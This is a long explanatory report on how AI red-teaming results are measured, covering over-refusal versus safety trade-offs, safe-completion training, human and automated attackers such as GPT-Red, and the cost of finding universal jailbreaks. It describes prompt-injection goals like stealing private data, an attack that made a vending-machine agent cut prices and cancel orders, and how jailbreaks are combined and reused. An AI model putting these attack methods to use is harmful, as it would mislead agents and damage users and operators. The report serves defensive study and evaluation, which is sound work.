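A score of zero probably means the test is now too easy to detect the remaining refusals. The tests also left out the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 passing about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the system refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These testers used different questions from Anthropic's, but their results show that a system can refuse too much even when the model inside it hardly ever does. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers block defensive security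 work less often than Fable 5's did, but still block some harmless requests as a precaution.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

Refusal training sorts requests into allowed and forbidden. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered one in full and refused the other because its wording sounded more malicious.

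Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and helpfulness includes indirect help such as a safe alternative or a clear reason for refusing. Suppose somebody asks how car thieves operate, a question OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer only in broad terms. Detailed instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A flat refusal and a broad overview might both score 1 for safety, but 0.1 and 0.7 for helpfulness, so their rewards would be 0.1 and 0.7. If the reward depended only on safety, the refusal and the overview would tie. Multiplying by helpfulness therefore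 lowers the reward for evasive answers, even when all the training prompts are attacks.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. They also compared o3, which was trained to refuse, with GPT-5, which was trained on safe completions. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. A reasoning model judged whether each reply was safe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The table shows how the results changed with safe-completion training.

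| Kind of request | Safety, matched models | Helpfulness, matched models | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

The matched models are better evidence because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. People compared the matched models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy, and broadly agreed with the automated judge. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87 per cent of the other replies. They found the safe-completion replies more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

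GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less severe than o3's. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is weak evidence about over-refusal. On the rating scale, a flat refusal scores 1, general safety information 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model can gain two points while still refusing what the person asked for. Benign requests test over-refusal better, and on those the matched models differed only slightly. The method's clearest advantage is on dual-use requests, where it made replies safer without making them less useful.

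The helpfulness average also leaves out unsafe replies, which can make an unsafe model look more helpful. If a model answers eight requests fully and safely and refuses two, it averages 3.4. If it gives unsafe answers to those two instead, they aren't counted and its average rises to 4. This is unlikely to explain much of the gain here, because safety mostly held steady or improved.

### How much of the fall is the model doing less?

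A measure of harm alone can't show whether a model refuses too much, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier checking replies for harm will correctly label an unnecessary refusal as safe.

With a set of legitimate look-alikes, one can make a rough estimate. Let *r*₀ and *r*₁ be the shares of look-alikes that the model refuses before and after training. The share of previously answered look-alikes that it now refuses is

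*d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀)

If the model had simply become more likely to refuse every request, harmful or not, its rate of harmful replies would have fallen from *h*₀ to *h*₀(1 − *d*). Any further fall means it has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or at responding safely to harmful requests.

Suppose harmful replies fall from 30 to 10 per cent while refusals of harmless look-alikes rise from 5 to 24 per cent. The model now refuses a fifth of the look-alikes it used to answer, so *d* is 0.2. Indiscriminate refusal at that rate would have reduced harmful replies only to 24 per cent. It therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 points, and the other 14 are a real gain.

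Adding the system prompt to Fable 5.1 cut harmful replies from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent. Indiscriminate refusal would have cut them only to about 5.31 per cent, so almost all of the improvement on those tests came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. But this estimate assumes that the harmless look-alikes are about as hard to judge as the harmful requests. If they are easier, the estimate overstates how much the model's judgment improved.

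Among the earlier projects, Facebook's attack-trained filter made a real gain, since it also interrupted fewer normal conversations. Redwood's injury filter was reliable mostly because it blocked so much harmless text. Anthropic didn't measure how often its rejection sampling worked by selecting evasive answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from evasion.

### What a study must report

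To let readers separate a real gain from extra caution, a study needs to report at least:

- how often the model refuses harmful requests, answers them safely and answers them harmfully
- how often it fully or partly refuses legitimate look-alikes, and how useful its other answers are
- the same figures before and after training, with the same system prompt and classifiers
- how often the complete system blocks ordinary requests
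- who or what judged the replies, since Al Hasan and Biswas found that automated judges agreed well about over-refusal but much less about harm

Companies often publish only part of the evidence needed to judge whether a model refuses too much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives safety scores as changes from the previous model and describes unjustified refusals as "low", so readers can't work out the actual rates. OpenAI plotted safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones for GPT-6 Astra, which improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. This is the right comparison, but OpenAI built its safety tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often users get harmful answers or unjustified refusals.

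In everyday use, the balance between harmful replies prevented and unnecessary refusals depends on how common each kind of request is. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects. At Anthropic's rates for Fable 5.1, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause 34 unnecessary refusals. With 100,000 legitimate requests, it would cause 340 unnecessary refusals. That might be worthwhile if the harmful replies concerned weapons, but not if they were mostly rude poems.

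## What do human attackers miss, and do automated attackers find it?

Human attackers mostly miss failures that take hundreds of attempts to find, that their usual methods don't reach, or that they don't know enough to recognise. Automated attackers search far more persistently, and the best of them now outperforms people at prompt injection. But they search only for what somebody has set them to find, and there is much less evidence that they outperform people at eliciting harmful content in general.

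### Too few attempts

People tend to give up quickly. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied Crucible, a public platform where users try to hack language models, and found that users working by hand averaged eight attempts per session. If an attack works on average once in 600 attempts, someone who stops after eight has about a 1.3 per cent chance of finding it, while someone who makes 600 has about a 63 per cent chance.

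Public contests make up for this by recruiting more people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest from late 2025 in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Prizes totaled $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. According to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, Gray Swan's larger contest earlier that year paid $171,000 for some 62,000 successes, or less than $3 each. Neither figure includes the cost of designing the scenarios and running the platform.

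Successful attacks become more expensive as models improve. In the late-2025 contest, 8.5 per cent of attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The contest paid an average of about 15 cents in prize money per attempt, so each success cost roughly $1.70 against Gemini and $30 against Claude.

Developers can't avoid the expense by collecting attacks on weaker models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of the successful attacks, none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly available model, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time.

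For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. So more attempts would probably have produced more successes, though many might have been variations on earlier ones.

### Habits and templates

A few dozen crowdworkers made most of Anthropic's early attacks, and the 50 most active people in the Gray Swan contest accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks. With small changes, the same attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

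Such a template shows developers a weakness that many models share, but training on all 63 attacks would probably add little beyond training on the first few.

Automated attackers also come to repeat certain kinds of attack, but it is easier to make their attacks more varied than to change how a few dozen human enthusiasts work. Developers can do it by training the attackers against several models at once, as Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI.

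### Missing languages and missing knowledge

Few people in the Gray Swan contest tried attacking in languages other than English. A language model that sorted the attempts by strategy labelled only 1,550 of them, about 0.6 per cent, as using non-English text or switching between languages to get past filters. These attempts succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for most other strategies. The models may have been good at resisting these attacks, or the few people who tried them may not have been very skilled.

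Automation should help here because a language model can write attacks in dozens of languages, but translating an attack does not add local knowledge. The South Korean tutor who attacked a model using what he had heard about parents' prejudices knew which insult to look for and why it would hurt. An automated attacker may have learned some of this from its training text, but the person or system judging the replies must also recognise the insult.

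Technical subjects raise a similar problem, because a person who knows no chemistry can't tell a working recipe from a convincing mistake, as Anthropic's researchers found with their crowdworkers. Automation shifts the need for expertise from the attacker to the judge. When OpenAI trained its automated attacker to elicit harmful content, each reply was scored by how close it came to a maximally harmful answer, which requires a person or model with enough expertise to identify what such an answer would contain.

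### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Many attacks on chat models work by outwitting them, which should become harder as the models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how quickly people will lose their advantage.

The attackers were 22 openly available language models whose safety training had been removed so that they would not refuse to attack. They targeted 29 models in more than 600 pairings, using four methods modelled on human tactics. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

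The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. For a given target, the success rate followed this formula:

logit(success rate) = *k* × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] + *b*

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Here *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* is the target's, both as fractions. The logit gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale, so an improvement from 95 to 98 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 53. Across most of the targets, the median line had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The researchers assumed a score of 89.8 per cent for a human attacker. The table shows the formula's predictions using these values.

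| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (same as the attacker) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The study used language models in place of human attackers, so its forecast depends on their being a good substitute. The forecast also treats human ability as fixed, but people learn from each other's discoveries and can use language models themselves. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a person who finds a weakness on one task will reuse it on others, which their automated methods did not do.

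An exam score is also a rough measure of skill at attacking. The attackers' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy more closely than their scores in science and engineering, possibly because attacks depend on persuasion. Exam scores also don't capture how much safety training a target has had. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted.

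The pattern was weaker in the Gray Swan contest, where the attackers were real people. More capable models were slightly harder to attack (a correlation of −0.31), but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8 per cent. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a developer's training methods matter more than raw capability. It is therefore too early to say whether or when people will become useless as attackers.

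The study is better evidence about automated attackers, which it tested directly. If more capable models make better attackers, a developer can use its latest model to attack the next one, keeping the attacker's capability close to the target's.

### From written questions to automated hacking

In 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues described an early version of this idea in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. This solved the problem of volume, but the system could flag only the kinds of harm that its classifier recognised.

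Later researchers tried to make the attacks more varied. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) describes an automated attacker that covered a wider range of inputs than other automated methods. It drew toxic replies from a chatbot to which human experts had added safeguards. Zhang-Wei Hong, who led the work, argued that lengthy red teaming before every release would become unsustainable as companies updated their models more often.

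By 2024 neither human nor automated attackers were consistently more successful. In *HarmBench*, the strongest automated attack did far better against Llama 2 than human-written jailbreaks. But the skilled human attackers in the study by Li and colleagues broke defences that had stopped nearly all automated single-message attacks.

Crucible allowed a larger comparison, with 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users between February 2024 and March 2025. Users had to extract a secret or manipulate a system in most of its 30 challenges, and they could type their attacks or write programs to send them. Mulla and colleagues identified automated sessions by their speed, timing and content, and counted how often users who attempted a challenge eventually solved it.

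| How the user worked | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| Both by hand and with automation | 63.1% |
| With automation only | 76.9% |

Users who automated any of their attempts solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried. Persistence probably explains much of their success. One automated session failed 613 times before succeeding.

The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session. That average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for the whole dataset. The totals imply an average of roughly 70, which is still about nine times the average for manual sessions.

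Users chose their own methods, so the comparison was not an experiment. People who can write an attack program may also be better attackers. But users had more reason to automate the hardest challenges, which would make automation look worse than it was. Some users probably turned to automation after failing by hand, which may explain why those who combined the two methods did worse than those who only automated.

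When people did succeed by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. Easy challenges account for part of the difference, because people can solve them in a minute without writing a program. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people look for promising ideas and use programs to try variations on them.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, also takes over much of the search for attack ideas. It is a language model trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and then received about as much additional training as the company's recent GPT-5 models get in reinforcement learning.

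OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders improve by competing. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. A program picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a web page. It also picks a place to hide an attack and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them. It then submits one.
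3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender does its task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

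The defender also has to complete its task, so it can't win by refusing to read anything. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared this self-play with training against fixed attackers. Defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

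### What the 84 and 13 per cent compare

OpenAI's best-known comparison used a copy of the scenarios from the late-2025 Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of them against GPT-5.1, compared with 13 per cent for people, according to Wallace and colleagues. Given this large gap, GPT-Red is very likely the better attacker on this task, but the two sides worked under different conditions.

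People could try an attack as often as they liked, read the agent's response and revise the attack before asking for a verdict. They could also switch freely to easier models or scenarios. They averaged about 585 attempts each across all the models and scenarios, but the 50 most active people raised that average, and most people made far fewer. GPT-5.1 was in only the last wave of the contest and received fewer attempts than any other model.

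GPT-Red had to attack GPT-5.1 in every scenario. It could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one final attack, so its 84 per cent is not a first-try success rate. The paper describes the number of tests only as limited. The testing tool could also return information that contestants did not see, including the probability GPT-5.1 gave to each token and feedback from automated judges.

The 13 per cent can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person successfully attacked GPT-5.1. Gray Swan's published collection includes 109 successful attacks on that model, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or nearly a third. The figure also can't be the success rate of all human attempts on GPT-5.1, because no model in the contest had a rate above 8.5 per cent.

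The figure is probably the average success rate of a selected set of finished human attacks. OpenAI took scenarios that came with a human attack and had GPT-Red write a replacement, which it tailored to GPT-5.1. If OpenAI used Gray Swan's whole collection of 2,679 attacks, people had aimed most of them at other models, which would give GPT-Red a considerable advantage.

GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test its attacks first. GPT-Red did better still. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people may therefore come from trial and error, which any capable model could do. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, similarly described it as "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

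Different definitions of success can also skew such comparisons. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's original task, but the automated attacks didn't have to meet this condition. In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply hid it from the user. OpenAI's comparison is fair only if its copy of the scenarios kept that rule.

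### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, which it released the same month. Wallace and colleagues report that the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections from GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the late-2025 contest | None |
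| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Known injections, strengthened, in search and other tools | 9.0% |
| Attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The 0.05 per cent figure covers only attacks from the same source as the training data. GPT-5.6 was less reliable on the attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, which included the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. Errors in the automatic scoring may explain some of these failures. But none of the human attacks worked, though they were not in the training data either, so the protection extended beyond GPT-Red's style.

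The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8 per cent for stronger injections. In practice the rate might be lower, because these tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products. But GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, and an attacker that had might succeed more often. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker.

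Wallace and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer only by doing less. They say that its general abilities were unaffected and that over-refusal tests showed no sign of it refusing legitimate requests by default, but the announcement gives no figures for this. Agents face a slightly different risk from chatbots, since an agent that is too suspicious of what it reads might ignore instructions in a setup guide that its user asked it to follow.

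An early version of GPT-Red, an automated attacker, found what Wallace and colleagues describe as a novel class of direct prompt injection. It worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. But people in the Gray Swan contest had used the same general idea in nearly 14,000 attempts at indirect attacks. It was their most successful strategy, though it worked only 4.3 per cent of the time. The contest covered more models and harder conditions, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but GPT-Red seems to have turned an idea that people also had into a much more reliable attack.

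### Harmful content is a different test

OpenAI didn't compare GPT-Red with people at getting a model to write hate speech or explain how to make a weapon, so none of these results shows that it beats them at this. OpenAI did train GPT-Red on such harmful requests, but less than on prompt injection.

GPT-5.6's large improvement on prompt injection did not carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, without its surrounding classifiers, on difficult multi-turn jailbreaks from internal red teaming, and it performed about as well as GPT-5.5. On a test of dangerous biology requests, its rate of safe replies fell slightly, from 95.8 to 94.3 per cent for the most severe category.

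Prompt injection is also easier to automate. A program can check whether an agent sent a file or made a payment, so the attacker gets a clear signal after every attempt. It is much harder to judge whether a story promotes a stereotype or whether a recipe would work, and an automated attacker can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### What people still do

People still decide what counts as harm. Others set the goals that GPT-Red pursued. For the 2025 contest, people at Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies designed the scenarios and decided that a successful attack also had to go unnoticed by the user. None of the eight earlier agent tests that Dziemian and colleagues reviewed had required this, so an attacker trained on any of them would not have been rewarded for hiding what it had done.

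People are also still better placed to notice failures nobody expected. OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice, but an automated attacker looking for dangerous advice would get no reward for reporting that. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. Their comparison couldn't test this because both the people and GPT-Red started from scenarios that someone else had written.

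Automated systems now do much of the routine judging. In the Gray Swan contest, a program usually checked what the agent did, and a language model scored its final reply. People deal mainly with disputes and difficult cases. In the contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second*, human judges reviewed contestants' appeals. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks on GPT-5.6, the automatic scoring recorded one success, but a person checked it and found the score was wrong. Experts in biology and cybersecurity also checked the examples OpenAI used to test GPT-5.6's monitoring system.

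Human attackers' advantage in particular forms of attack seems the least likely to last. Panfilov and colleagues noted in 2025 that people had discovered several forms, including attacks spread over many messages, that did not arise naturally from automated methods but worked on many models once found. GPT-Red's training now includes attacks over several messages and attacks hidden in images. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less practice at these and plans to give it more.

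Developers are still paying people to attack their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a three-week challenge with large prizes. The US government's AI testing centre took part in the 2025 contest. Its parent agency, NIST, calls such competitions a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand attack.

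### How the work was divided for GPT-5.6

OpenAI automated most of its search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one older data-centre chip for about 80 years. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's ability. With nothing blocking its replies, the model completed 83.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. The jailbreaks that people found for Claude Opus 4 had greatly reduced its accuracy, so an automated search can evidently find attacks that preserve much more of a model's ability.

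Four private companies also tested the safeguards for over a month, combining experts' manual attacks with automated ones. They could build on what they had learned from testing earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI let them see how its classifiers labelled each message and how its safety model reasoned about it, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before the launch.

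The UK AI Security Institute had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing. Its success despite OpenAI's very large automated search is good evidence that a developer also needs outside testers. But OpenAI doesn't say how much of this work the institute's staff did by hand, so the result doesn't show whether those testers need to be people.

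## What does a red-teaming result say about how safe a model is?

A red-teaming result shows how well a model resisted a particular group of attackers, given the time they had, the harms they sought and how their success was judged. Changing any of these can greatly change the attack success rate, even if the model stays the same. A successful attack proves that the model can fail, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because someone else might have succeeded.

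### Why rates from different exercises don't compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that people often judge one AI model safer than another using attack success rates that aren't comparable, because studies rarely spell out what their rates are estimating. This is like calling a new medical treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. For a fair comparison, the two rates must estimate comparable things, and each must be accurate.

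Attackers differ greatly in skill. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people attacked 26 models in a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, and 1,179 of them succeeded at least once. A company that picked two of these people at random would probably have picked two who never succeeded.

A red-teaming result also depends on how long testers have with the model, and that time seems to be getting shorter. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

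The success rate can also depend on what counts as an attempt. In an earlier contest with eight anonymous models, Gray Swan logged 64,844 submissions, of which 4,389 (6.8 per cent) succeeded. But the models had written 606,345 replies, so the success rate per reply was 0.7 per cent. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if it worked on every test case for a given behaviour. A looser standard would have raised both figures.

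How often attacks succeed also depends on the length of the conversation and the model's settings. In tests described in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time with a single message and 24.68 per cent of the time over several. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the rate was almost 35 percentage points lower over several messages than with a single one. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate over several messages by almost 45 percentage points.

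Models are guarded much better against some harms than others. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The average time in an exercise that mixes the two therefore depends on how much of each it includes.

The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the judge that decides which responses are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 model responses. A classifier built for this task caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful responses, and 83.5 per cent of its flags were correct. Three general chat models caught between 6 and 65 per cent. At these rates, for every 100 responses that people considered harmful, the classifier would count about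 117 successful attacks, and the chat model that caught the fewest would count six or seven.

### One per cent, a hundred times

The formula for finding a rare failure with random requests also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At 1 per cent per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The table also includes the rates for GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3 per cent), the hardest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4 per cent), the easiest.

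| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The difference between the best and worst models is very large for an attacker who gives up after ten tries, but it nearly disappears for one who makes a thousand. A developer deciding whether a low attack success rate is low enough therefore also has to estimate how persistent its attackers will be, and whether it would notice and ban them before they succeed.

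Real attempts are rarely independent, and repeating a request that never works gains the attacker nothing. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's replies more random, the chance of success on individual requests changed considerably, but the average success rate stayed almost the same except at the most random settings. So two models with the same average could differ greatly under repeated attack. People also improve with practice, as Facebook's attackers did.

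### Rates, hours and dollars

Instead of a success rate, testers can report how long it takes to find a failure or how much it costs. If every attempt takes *t* minutes, costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, finding the first failure takes *t*/*p* minutes and costs *c*/*p* dollars on average. For example, if each attempt takes three minutes, costs 20 cents and has a 1 per cent chance of success, the averages are five hours and $20.

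Success rate and the time needed to find a failure can rank attackers differently. Suppose a careful attacker spends half an hour on each attempt and succeeds one time in five, while an impatient one sends a message every 30 seconds and succeeds one time in a hundred. The careful attacker's success rate is 20 times as high, but finding a failure takes that attacker two and a half hours on average, compared with 50 minutes for the impatient one.

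The time needed to break a model also shows progress that a verdict of "broken" would hide. Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed to jailbreak some models had gone from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. Redwood also used time to show that its injury filter had become harder to beat. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on the tester, since an expert with good tools may need minutes where a beginner needs days.

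Estimating the cost of breaking a model makes it easier to think about who could afford an attack. But if a developer halves the price of using its model, the cost of breaking it by brute force also halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Cost estimates may also leave out skilled labour, which is usually the largest expense.

### What it costs to break a frontier model

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ranked four frontier models by the cost of breaking them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, public code and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500 combinations.

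The researchers tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. If an attack worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more, and then on the full set of 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the full set in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
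|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 (estimate) |

This is unusually clean evidence of how much the attacker matters, because both searches used the same building blocks, requests and judges. On Grok, 6.3 per cent of the random attacks became universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. However, the models ranked in the same order in both searches, and the same areas were weakest.

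The ranking is more reliable than the prices. Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried. The $58 is the total spent on Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, many of which may be variations on one idea. The researchers also estimated that finding and confirming a single jailbreak in a chosen area would cost an attacker between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. Skipping the quick first screening raised the cost for Gemini to as much as $6,200. None of these figures includes the work of building the tools.

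FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims somewhat more than the technical report. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every area tested. In the report, $58 is the cost of developing a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one area, and no jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 met the standard for reliability in biology.

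Mistaking a failed attack for a success is a common judging error. FAR.AI's three automated judges scored every reply, and together they made this error on 2.3 per cent of the replies that people considered failures. If such errors were independent, an attacker who collected 100 harmless replies would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one false success. One error can badly distort a study that counts the best of many attempts, but it can't turn a failed attack into a universal jailbreak, which must succeed on most of 72 requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that faulty judging may explain some of the reported gains from one best-of-many attack, and that leading automated judges did no better than chance on average under the conditions such studies create. FAR.AI's judges also missed 23.6 per cent of real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

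### What it means to find nothing

The $14,000 estimate rests on a standard rule for tests without failures. If each random trial has a chance *p* of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.3 per cent of such attacks would work. Someone choosing attacks at random would then need at least 333 tries, on average, to find one that works.

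Timm and colleagues state with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least the estimated amount. This is too strong, because the calculation sets a minimum for the average cost, and some attackers will spend less than the average. At a success rate of 0.3 per cent, an attacker needs 333 tries on average but has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within that number. The estimate is also the same for Claude, GPT and the biology safeguards of the two weaker models. It reflects the size of the test, so it can't show which safeguards are strongest.

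A more serious limitation is that the rule covers only attacks drawn at random from the same source. An attacker who adapts may find an attack that a random search might not produce in a million tries. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the model's responses because of their cost, but noted that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* also reports a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI rightly calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Failing the test is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing it rules out only some low-effort, well-known attacks.

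### Live contests and reused attacks

Gray Swan's tracker combines two kinds of test. In its Arena contests, people attack models without knowing which ones they are. The company reuses attacks from these contests in private benchmarks, which it runs on each new model. In November 2026, the chance that a single attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

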